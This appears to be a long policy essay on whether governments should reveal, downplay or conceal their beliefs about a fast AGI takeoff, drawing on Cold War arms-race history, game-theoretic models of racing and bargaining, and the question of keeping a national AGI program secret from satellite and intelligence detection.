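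The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The Bulletin, following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, says that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four, but the State Department's text of the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) gives the range in the table. An October 1963 estimate, also published by the State Department, gives four as the total number of launchers the Soviets ever deployed for their first ICBM. The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961, so it was ahead on any of the joint figures.

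The Air Force, which would get most of the money for American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird, two former CIA analysts, find this unsurprising in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Army and Navy gave lower estimates, but they had an interest too, since money for Air Force missiles might otherwise have gone to them. There was also honest confusion, because until January 1960 the estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviets could build, which Americans then compared with the number the United States actually planned to build.

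At least one American official also treated Soviet talk as evidence of a large missile force. In September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief gave four reasons for dissenting, one of which was that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was acting tough to make a small force look large.

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the country had fallen behind in missiles. The National Park Service explains that the Eisenhower administration could not refute this "missile gap" in public without revealing its spy flights. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, began checking the size of the gap in January 1961. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told WGBH, a public television station, that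 by February or March they knew the United States was ahead. Gilpatric may have remembered more certainty than there was, because the intelligence agencies' joint estimate of Soviet missiles did not fall low enough to support that conclusion until September, after the new Corona satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union.

The buildup continued anyway. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare says that Kennedy's team settled on 1,200 ICBMs that November, later cut to 1,000. That was half what the Air Force wanted, but about 50% more than Kennedy and McNamara thought justified. Early in 1962 Kennedy blamed the excess on Congress's demand for missiles, which he did not think could be "rationally defended". By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in silos and 656 missile launchers on submarines, according to *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec.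 of Defense Robert McNamara* (McNamara, 1967).

Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles are the best historical support for the idea that declarations provoke rivals. He exaggerated the Soviet lead, and the United States responded by building a force he could not match. But his claims were not the only cause. The Soviet Union really had launched Sputnik and tested a missile, and Democrats, the Air Force and missile contractors all had reasons to believe the worst.

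It is less clear that the American buildup provoked the Soviet one that followed. In 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, asked whether such a large American force might encourage Moscow to build more. By 1968 the Soviet Union had 858 ICBMs to America's 1,054, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. But according to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers, and work on their second-generation missile dated from about 1958. The American buildup may still have raised their target.

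### The Gilpatric speech

Once Washington knew it was ahead, it had to decide whether to say so. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and exposing his bluff might restrain him, but it might also alarm him into a faster buildup and reveal how good American intelligence had become.

On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told a group of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had about 600 strategic bombers, six missile submarines and dozens of ICBMs. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the country could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Kennedy had approved the text, Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that month. In a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Gilpatric said the speech was aimed at the Soviet Union, over Berlin,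 and at America's NATO allies.

Two days later the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Party congress that "the threat does not frighten us" and boasted of much bigger warheads. The Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb at the end of the month, but Khrushchev had announced the test several days before Gilpatric spoke, so the plan to hold it was not a reply to him.

Some historians connect the speech to Khrushchev's decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba the following year. Michael Beschloss, for example, argues in *The Crisis Years* (1991) that it publicly humiliated Khrushchev. The military logic of the decision is fairly strong. American analysts expected no large increase in Soviet ICBMs until late 1962 at the earliest, but thought the Soviet Union already had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet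 territory.

The dates fit this explanation. Khrushchev set out a deliberate high-risk policy to the Presidium, the Soviet leadership, in January 1962, according to the website JFK: The Last Speech, and the Cuban deployment became part of it. But the evidence for a link is mostly timing and motive, and Khrushchev had other motives. He wanted to deter another invasion of Cuba like the American-backed one of April 1961, and he worried that Cuba was drifting toward China. The United States was also installing missiles in Turkey.

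Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Khrushchev already knew before the speech that he was behind, and worried about it while he was boasting. He learned from the speech that Americans knew it too and were willing to tell everyone, which mattered because he had been relying on a bluff.

Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* blames the myth of a missile gap more than its exposure, because belief in the gap contributed to the decision to send 105 American missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey. (It also dates Gilpatric's speech to October 1962 instead of October 1961.) If both accounts are partly right, Khrushchev's false claim to be ahead and Washington's true one each made the crisis more likely.

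Gilpatric's speech probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, but nobody has shown that he would have decided otherwise without it. It was also an unusual declaration, since Gilpatric said that the United States was ahead, not that it meant to race. If the speech did provoke Khrushchev, he responded with a shortcut, because he could move existing missiles much sooner than he could build enough new ones. A country that hears it is far behind in AI might likewise prefer theft or sabotage to a crash program.

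### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, is the closest parallel to a publicly announced Manhattan Project for AGI. President Reagan announced the missile defense plan on March 23, 1983, and Americans immediately began debating publicly whether it could work, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* recounts. A working system might have weakened the Soviet nuclear deterrent, and some people expect superintelligence to weaken nuclear deterrents too.

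Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Party secretary who oversaw the defense industry. The papers are one official's files and sometimes leave the reason for a decision unclear, but they are much better evidence than anything outsiders have on Chinese AI policy.

Soviet leaders denounced the plan at once, but neither they nor the military grasped its scale at first. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov judged that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defense industry was much more enthusiastic, because it could use an American program to argue for funding its own, and it went ahead despite the commission's doubts.

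On July 15, 1985, nearly 28 months after Reagan's speech, the Soviet leadership approved two large research packages, one on ground-based defenses and the other on weapons in space. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered missile defense, but did not commit to deploying one.

Most of the projects already existed. The space package even included the Mir space station and ordinary navigation satellites. Podvig thinks that the industry grouped them with the response to SDI to secure more reliable funding. These four projects show the mixture:

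| Project | Started | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Skif, a laser in space for attacking satellites | 1976 | Sped up in 1985, and work stopped by September 1987 |
| A-135, a missile defense for Moscow | By 1978 | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| Kamin, a system of space mines | 1985 | Probably ended soon after the Soviet collapse |
| Naryad-V, a ground-launched weapon against satellites | 1985 | One suborbital test of the interceptor, in November 1990 |

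Podvig concludes that very few of the projects were new, that most existed only on paper, and that the package probably put no measurable stress on the Soviet economy. This is evidence against the popular claim that SDI helped bankrupt the Soviet Union. Similarly, if Beijing announced a long list of AGI programs, many might be existing AI projects under a new name, and an American who counted them all as new would greatly overestimate China's response.

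Skif shows how quickly such a response could lose support. In 1985 Soviet leaders ordered a launch as early as 1986, although the spacecraft would be little more than a mockup. Weapons tests in space were then a central dispute between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik meeting in October 1986. Soviet officials canceled the experiments on board that might have looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft took off in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and that failure may have spared Moscow a diplomatic setback.

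By then Soviet planners had found cheaper ways to counter SDI. Missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, spin so that a laser could not heat one spot, or release decoys, and other weapons could attack the American satellites. The leadership approved this approach in the summer of 1987. Most of the missile measures were contingency plans never carried out, but having them made it easier for the leadership to stop insisting on limits to SDI and to negotiate cuts in nuclear weapons.

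One Soviet program outside the response to SDI helps separate the effect of words from the effect of conduct. In November 1984 the United States carried out a second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later Moscow responded by approving a similar weapon, called Kontakt. The two responses are not strictly comparable, since one weapon is easier to approve than a whole research program, but the response to the president's SDI speech took more than two years and consisted mostly of old projects.

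Reagan's announcement of SDI provoked a Soviet reaction. Podvig thinks the program mainly emboldened people in the Soviet Union who benefited from the arms race, and it encouraged work on missiles that could get through American defenses. But the Soviet attempt to match the American program lasted only about two years. This supports the claim that declaring a race strengthens a rival's hawks, but it also suggests that a declaration doesn't necessarily start a lasting race for the same technology.

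If Beijing took as long to respond to the U.S.-China commission's November 2024 recommendation as Moscow took to respond to Reagan, a Chinese crash program would appear around March 2027. The lack of a visible one in early 2026 would then be weak evidence that the recommendation had done no harm.

### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

The United States and the Soviet Union were already in an arms race during the missile gap, the Gilpatric speech and SDI. Those cases can show whether a declaration speeds up or redirects a race, but not whether it starts one with a rival that was holding back. Germany had held back, but the United States kept its atomic bomb project secret. So none of the four cases directly tests the claim that declaring a race could start one with China.

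The Bulletin chose the German bomb and the missile gap as examples of mistaken fears, so its list naturally makes fear look foolish. Someone who favored racing could instead cite the mid-1960s, when American analysts underestimated the Soviet buildup. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600–700 Soviet ICBM launchers in fiscal 1968, while an earlier official estimate had forecast 514–582. Even the missile gap looks different if the account continues past 1961. The alarm was plainly false that year, but by 1968 the Soviet Union had hundreds of the missiles that Americans had feared.

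Governments often announce national efforts, but historians rarely write about the ones other countries ignored, so looking only at famous cases also makes provocation seem more common than it is. Other cases could strengthen the argument, though. In the early 1980s Japan publicly launched its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and alarm about it helped persuade the US government to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program that Levin and Maas think came too early to succeed.

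### Where AI differs

AI's commercial value weakens all of these parallels. Only governments bought ICBMs, and Skif ended when it lost political support. Chinese companies can sell AI, so they have reason to develop it whether or not Washington declares a race. A declaration would therefore start less new work in China than the phrase "starting a race" suggests. But if it did draw the Chinese government into a race, officials who later changed their minds would find the work harder to stop than Skif was.

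Open publication makes some bluffs much harder. Khrushchev could exaggerate his missile force because foreigners could not inspect it, whereas anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it. Gibbons cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful general technology. But published models and papers reveal little about a government's plans.

Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap because an ICBM complex had a recognizable shape and took about two years to build. A large data center is visible too, but from above it looks much the same whether it is training an AGI or running chatbots. Groves could wait for troops to reach the German laboratories, and Kennedy for more photographs, but an official worried about a Chinese AGI program would find it much harder to say what evidence would be enough to call off the race.

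## When does a state gain by revealing, downplaying or concealing its takeoff beliefs?

In 1961, the Kennedy administration told Moscow how strong American nuclear forces were, based on weapons it could count. But a government that expects a fast takeoff has only a forecast to disclose. The forecast could still be valuable to a rival that doesn't already expect a fast takeoff, because the rival could learn from it what to build.

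Suppose American officials privately expect a fast and decisive takeoff, while Chinese officials regard AI as an important industrial technology. The Americans could reveal their belief, in public or directly to Beijing. They could downplay it by claiming to expect a slower or less decisive takeoff. Or they could conceal it by avoiding the subject and hiding any budgets or projects that would give it away.

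Treating a government as having a single belief is a simplification. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and politicians within one government think about uncertainty differently. A president who wants to conceal a belief needs all of these groups to keep quiet, including people who never held it.

### What each option gains and costs

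Revealing that it expects a takeoff makes it easier for a state to raise money at home and persuade allies to join export controls. Serious talks also nearly require it, since no state negotiates limits on a technology it considers implausible. It might deter a rival by convincing it that the United States will become much stronger, but the rival might instead choose to confront the United States soon, while it can still win. The main risk is that a rival that was not racing may start. A declaration might also prompt the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

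A state can delay a rival's AI buildup by downplaying its own takeoff beliefs. If American officials publicly describe AI as an ordinary technology, Chinese officials have less reason to move money from factories to giant computing clusters. But the American officials will then struggle to justify asking Congress for $100 billion or for strict safety rules. If a memo showing their real beliefs leaks, Beijing will learn both what Washington believes and that it lied, and will discount what American diplomats say next.

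A state can conceal its beliefs without lying, so being found out damages trust less than being caught in a lie would. Concealment also protects a lead for as long as the secret lasts. But it leaves a rival to guess, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A cautious Chinese analyst might therefore assume the worst, and in an assurance game that suspicion could be enough to start the race the secrecy was supposed to prevent.

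Secrecy and openness can also each protect against attack, but a government cannot easily use both for the same facility. Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists hiding AGI facilities as one way to make an attack look unlikely to succeed, and transparency as one way to make it look unnecessary.

### A declaration that includes the danger

Whether revealing the belief starts a race depends partly on what else the message contains. Suppose reaching AGI first would be worth 100 to the rival if AGI is decisive, and a racing program would cost it 5. Let b be the probability the rival assigns to AGI being decisive, and assume for simplicity that it would win if it raced. It races if 100b is greater than 5, which means b must be above 5%.

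Suppose racing costs the rival 5. If the Americans stay silent, b is 2% and racing is worth only 2 to the rival, so it does not race. An American declaration raises b to 10% and the value of racing to 10, so the rival races.

Suppose the declaration also persuades the rival that, if the technology is real, building it carries a 30% chance of losing 100 instead of winning the prize. The expected value of racing is then 0.1 × (70 − 30) = 4, which is less than the cost. The rival therefore holds back, even though it now thinks the prize is five times as likely as it did before.

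The warning could easily fail. The rival will race anyway unless it puts the risk above 25%. If the declaration had raised b to 15%, racing would have been worth 6, and the same warning would have failed. An American official who wanted to keep the rival from racing would have to persuade it that the danger is high without raising its belief in the prize too much.

The example also assumes that only the racer's own project creates the hazard. Suppose instead that the Americans are building the same system, that it would carry the same 30% risk for everyone, and that only the winner's system gets built. The rival can no longer avoid the danger by staying out. If it holds back, it loses 3 on average. If it races, it expects to gain 4 at a cost of 5, a net loss of 1, so racing is the better choice.

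The example gives a rival that holds back a payoff of zero, which assumes that an American victory would do it no harm. If the rival expected to lose more than 10 from that victory, it would again do better by racing, even if the hazard fell only on the racer. A government that feared subjugation would expect to lose much more than that. The warning therefore works best when the United States is holding back too, because a president who announces a race while describing its dangers gives the rival a reason to ignore the warning.

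A state that downplays its beliefs and is then exposed ends up worse off than if it had declared them honestly. People tend to hide what matters, so the rival might conclude from a leaked memo that b is 20%. If the rival still believed in the 30% risk, racing would be worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, and it would race. A warning could have kept it out at the start, but would come too late after the leak.

### Why the rival might not believe the warning

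In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explained why states do not simply tell each other what they know. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, and one has a 70% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. War is worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker one, so both would prefer any deal that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. They might fight anyway if only the stronger state knows the odds, because a state with a 50% chance of winning would also claim 70% to get a better deal. The weaker state knows this and discounts the claim.

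Takeoff beliefs are slightly different, since they are about the world as well as about the state that holds them. A Chinese official who hears that takeoff will be fast can ask Chinese scientists, who may know enough to judge. But the incentives are awkward for anyone hoping to use the combined message above. A country in the lead would like its rival to think that racing is dangerous whether or not it is, so the rival has a good reason to doubt the warning. It has less reason to doubt the part about the prize, which a leader trying to keep others out would hardly exaggerate. The rival may therefore believe exactly the half that makes it race. (It can also suspect that the speaker is exaggerating the prize to get money at home, which would help a little.)

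A government would be more persuasive if it did something that only a sincere government would find worthwhile. For example, a government that slowed its own program because of the danger would be harder to dismiss than one that only talked about it.

Fearon's other explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies both explanations to superintelligence, treats this one as more important. The more decisive Washington says AGI will be, the harder it is for Beijing to trust an American promise to share the benefits. Revealing a belief that AGI will be decisive can therefore open talks while showing why an agreement might not last.

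### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Armed forces have long faced a similar choice about secret weapons. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but has not yet told anyone, so the machine deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

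Green and Long suggest that officials ask how unique a capability is and how easily the enemy could counter it. Both considerations favored concealing CANOPY WING, an alleged American program of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. It would have been very valuable in a war, and Moscow could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly cheaply. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defense radio. It had other ways to listen, the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was unlikely to change its habits quickly, and the recordings showed that Moscow was lying.

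Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), applies the argument to long peacetime competitions. They find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may not be able to respond. Holmes's review, *Article Review 145* (2020), explains why peacetime changes the balance between revealing and concealing. Rivals are then competing to impress allies and voters as well as each other, and they can't do that with a weapon nobody knows about.

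The idea of uniqueness applies fairly well to takeoff beliefs. If American officials expect a fast takeoff because they have read published papers, they give away little by saying so. If they expect it because an unreleased model has begun to improve its successors with hardly any human help, the belief rests on something unique, and revealing it shows the rival that such improvement is possible.

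The comparison with submarine tracking is weaker for the enemy's response. The Soviets responded by making their submarines harder to track, but a rival responds to a takeoff belief by adopting it, which requires no resources and is hard to reverse. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the related risk that technology will spread. An idea can spread much faster than the equipment needed to act on it, so whether the rival can catch up matters more than whether it understands the idea.

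Holmes stresses that a state can reveal some information and conceal the rest. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. An AI laboratory does something similar when it shows what a model can do but keeps the training method secret. This protects the method, but it would not keep a rival from racing if the demonstration convinced the rival that takeoff was near.

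In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes a more aggressive use of partial disclosure: making competitors spend money countering a capability they only half understand. With AI this could easily backfire, because a rival that wrongly believes in a fast takeoff will still end up with more chips and better models. A rival that wastes money on the wrong countermeasure to a bomber just has less to spend on other weapons.

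Secrecy can also hinder planning within the government. Participants in classified war games often lack clearance for the most secret programs. According to Green and Long, one American war-gamer called such programs "magic pixie dust" because the players had to trust that they existed and would work. If only a few officials may discuss a fast takeoff, the people who plan for emergencies, guard the data centers or negotiate with China will make plans that don't account for one.

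### When looking weak pays

In November 1950 American commanders in Korea thought that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were facing over 440,000 UN troops. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country, and they broke the UN offensive. Hiding them gave China surprise, but China had wanted to stop the Americans from unifying Korea, and a visible army might have done that without a war. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains why a strong state might hide the strength that would make its threats believable.

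In Slantchev's model, a challenger, who is either strong or weak, demands a share of a prize. The rival can accept or go to war, and if it chooses war, it can pay to arm first. Arming is worth the price only against a strong challenger. The challenger therefore wants to look strong while bargaining but weak if bargaining fails.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, each side loses 10 if they fight, and the rival spends another 20 if it arms. A strong challenger wins 80% of the time against an unarmed rival and 50% against an armed one. For a weak challenger, those chances are 30% and 20%. Arming therefore saves the rival an average of 30 against a strong challenger but only 10 against a weak one. Since arming takes 20, the rival arms if it thinks the challenger is more than 50% likely to be strong.

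In equilibrium, a strong challenger can demand 80, which reveals its strength and brings a 37.5% chance of war with an armed rival. It can instead ask for 65, as a weak challenger would, and be sure of getting it. Both choices are worth 65 on average. If the rival initially sees a 60% chance that the challenger is strong, a strong challenger pretends to be weak two-thirds of the time. In other versions, the smaller share is worth less to a strong challenger than war, even with an armed rival. It then pretends to be weak only if the rival might refuse and fight unprepared.

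In the model, raising the strong challenger's chance of beating an unarmed rival from 80% to 90% makes deception more valuable, yet the challenger attempts it only a third of the time. The rival has more to lose from being unprepared, so it arms once it sees a one-in-three chance of facing a strong challenger. Something similar should happen with takeoff. The more decisive a surprise AGI would be, the less suspicion a sensible rival needs before it starts preparing, and the harder the surprise is to achieve. This applies only if the rival already understands the stakes, and an American who downplays takeoff hopes to prevent that understanding.

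Slantchev's argument depends on the rival being able to arm after the challenger reveals its strength. If the rival could not, a strong challenger would have no reason to fear revealing it. For AGI, the case for downplaying or concealing is therefore strongest against a rival with the chips, money and researchers to respond, and weak against one that could not respond even if it knew.

The model also suggests that silence should not reassure anyone, because a state that has not shown its strength may be saving it for later. Slantchev thinks democracies are at a disadvantage in hiding their strength, because the open debate that makes their threats more believable also makes it harder for them to feign weakness. An American president would find it hard to tell Congress that AGI will decide the country's future while telling Beijing that it is ordinary commercial software.

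Successful deception also makes the rival harder to read. If Washington has spent years encouraging Beijing to think that takeoff is far away, it can't treat Beijing's calm as evidence for that view.

### Is a race safer when both sides know the score?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that once both countries are racing, it can be dangerous for them to know more about each other's progress. In the paper's model, each team draws a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and 0 if it doesn't care who wins.

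For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they know neither side's capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if that capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are very capable. Public information is therefore the most dangerous in the first column, but private information is worse in the second, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

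These results depend on the country with the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. In its model, a number m sets how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. If k₁ and k₂ are the two countries' scores, the first country's chance of winning is e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)). A lead of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning if m is 5, and a 98% chance if m is 20.

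When the model includes luck, open information is often safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when the race's decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart but cut corners if they learn they are close, and the corner-cutting matters more in a decisive race. As in the earlier model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but a government cannot choose to be ignorant of its own laboratories.

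Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Sputnik, which showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead and led the United States to hurry its own satellite program. They also cite South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without any rival racing to match it. This is weaker evidence for concealment than it seems, because South Africa's neighbors had little capacity to respond, and suspicion alone led Washington to cut off nuclear fuel. Their account of the missile gap mistakenly describes Soviet leaders as knowing they were ahead when they were behind, but the case still fits their argument that a country can take risks because it wrongly believes it is losing.

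In both models, the countries are already racing, and what they know about each other is fixed in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the decisions to enter the race and to disclose information. So neither model can be used to predict whether an American declaration would prompt China to start racing. Both models also concern information about capabilities, while a takeoff belief is about what those capabilities are worth.

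Takeoff beliefs still fit into the models because they affect how countries see the race. A country that expects a fast takeoff thinks a lead of months could be decisive, which makes m high, and that losing would be terrible, which makes enmity high even between countries that aren't otherwise hostile. The risk of disaster generally rises with both. If Washington persuades a rival that takeoff will be fast, it makes the race more dangerous before either country has learned anything about the other's progress. It also pushes the race toward the range in which open information does harm, where the most dangerous thing to tell a rival is probably that the two countries are about even. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly warn against unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress.

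A state that reveals its takeoff beliefs can also offer its rival a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is within certain limits. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Telling such a country about takeoff is less likely to produce a reckless competitor.

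### Which option does best?

The choice also depends on how long a secret would last. Suppose an honest declaration, with its warning, would keep the rival out of the race 60% of the time, and that concealment works until someone exposes the secret. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, the secret has a 66% chance of lasting four years and a 59% chance of lasting five. Concealment therefore does better than the declaration if takeoff will be over within four years, but not if it will take five or more. A government that expects takeoff soon has more reason to keep quiet than one that expects an equally fast takeoff in the 2040s. It is also more likely to overestimate how well it can keep a secret, because a program is largest, and so hardest to hide, when it is close to success.

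The table applies these arguments to a government that wants to avoid a race but also doesn't want to lose one. A rival is "near the threshold" if it would race once it became slightly more convinced that the prize was decisive. The recommendations are judgments, since no single model covers all three conditions.

| Rival's prior belief in a decisive prize | Can it catch up? | Chance of exposure | Best option | Main reason |
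|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Low | Conceal | A declaration could wake a capable rival, and there is no need to lie to one that isn't worried |
| Low | Yes | High | Reveal early, with the danger | The rival will find out anyway, and will listen more to a government it has not caught hiding something |
| Low | No | Either | Reveal, if the project is safe from attack | The rival cannot race, and the state gains support at home and among allies |
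| Near the threshold | Yes | Low | Downplay, but only for a short time | Silence might look suspicious enough to start the race |
| Near the threshold | Yes | High | Reveal, with the danger and evidence of restraint | An exposed lie would push the rival over the threshold |
| High | Yes | Either | Reveal intentions and safety risks, but conceal how close the race is | The rival no longer needs waking, and a visible near-tie encourages both sides to cut corners |
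| High | No | Either | Reveal the lead and offer terms | The rival may accept a deal, though it may try sabotage if the terms humiliate it |

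## Could a national AGI program be kept secret?

A government with a crash program for AGI could try to hide that the program exists, how large it is, how far it has progressed, and its methods and the weights of its models (the files of numbers that training produces). Some of these secrets could leak without the others. A rival might know about the program for years without being able to copy it, or might steal the weights without learning how they were made.

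The government also has to decide who it most needs to keep the program secret from. General Groves hid the Manhattan Project from American voters far more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

### What the Manhattan Project hid

American physicists began withholding fission research from publication before the Army took over the work. In 1940 they set up a committee that asked authors to hold back papers that might help Germany, and most agreed.

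In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, and he wondered why nobody abroad had responded. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched the foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and found that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working in secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

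Flyorov had worked out from the absence of published papers that a program existed and roughly what it was for, but he could not infer its size, progress or methods. The Soviet government already had better evidence than his letter, which popular accounts sometimes credit with starting the Soviet program. Its agents in London had been reporting on British bomb research since autumn 1941.

At home, the government relied on editors to cooperate voluntarily. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium. But the request also revealed to thousands of editors that atomic energy mattered to the war.

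Some information about the Manhattan Project became public despite the secrecy. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a mysterious closed city in New Mexico, run by a "second Einstein" named Oppenheimer. That month's *Astounding Science Fiction* included a story about a uranium-235 bomb, and Army agents questioned the author and the editor, who had used published physics. In August a commentator on a national radio network talked about work on an atomic explosive. Security officers also investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information inside the project.

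None of this seems to have helped Germany. Rumors of American work reached Berlin, but when German scientists interned in England heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe the bomb was atomic.

Congress was easier to manage than the press. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about Hanford in 1943 and stopped when the secretary of war asked him to. He got a full briefing only in late April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. Early that year Representative Albert Engel threatened to question the spending on the House floor, and the War Department eventually took him and a few colleagues to see Oak Ridge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, writes in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it secret partly because they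 feared Congress would cut off their money.

The serious leaks came from people authorized to work on the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had been a Soviet agent since 1941 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, approached Soviet intelligence that autumn. Neither knew about the other. By mid-1945, Fuchs had handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and news of the coming test. Security officers investigated 1,500 cases of loose talk but missed both men. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s.

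| | American public and most of Congress | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Hidden until August 1945 | Heard rumors, but leading scientists did not take them seriously | Knew by 1942 |
| Size | Hidden, though neighbors could see the plants | Apparently never knew | Knew in part |
| Progress | Hidden until August 1945 | Apparently never knew | Knew a good deal by 1945 |
| Methods | Hidden until the Army published an outline that August | Apparently never knew | Had the main design by mid-1945 |

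Groves therefore kept all four secrets from the American public for about three years, until the government chose to announce the bomb. But the Soviet Union, which later became America's rival, learned at least part of each one. The Soviet column is the better guide for an AGI program because China has a large intelligence service and, unlike wartime Germany, plenty of access to American companies and research.

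### What satellites and power lines reveal

Germany had no way to photograph the Manhattan Project's plutonium site at Hanford, but today anyone can buy satellite images of a data center. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists the largest one, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

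Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a small private group finds AI data centers. The group starts with news stories, company announcements and building permits, then searches satellite pictures for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers found the site by looking for freshly cleared land and buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. By December 2026 they estimated that their database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency with better satellites, informants and intercepted messages should find more.

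Outsiders can learn about a data center they cannot visit. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used pictures of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to count the cooling units on the roofs. They then estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Other pictures showed water vapor above a tower and colored smears around the fans, which suggested that the fans were turning. Finally, they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips the buildings contained.

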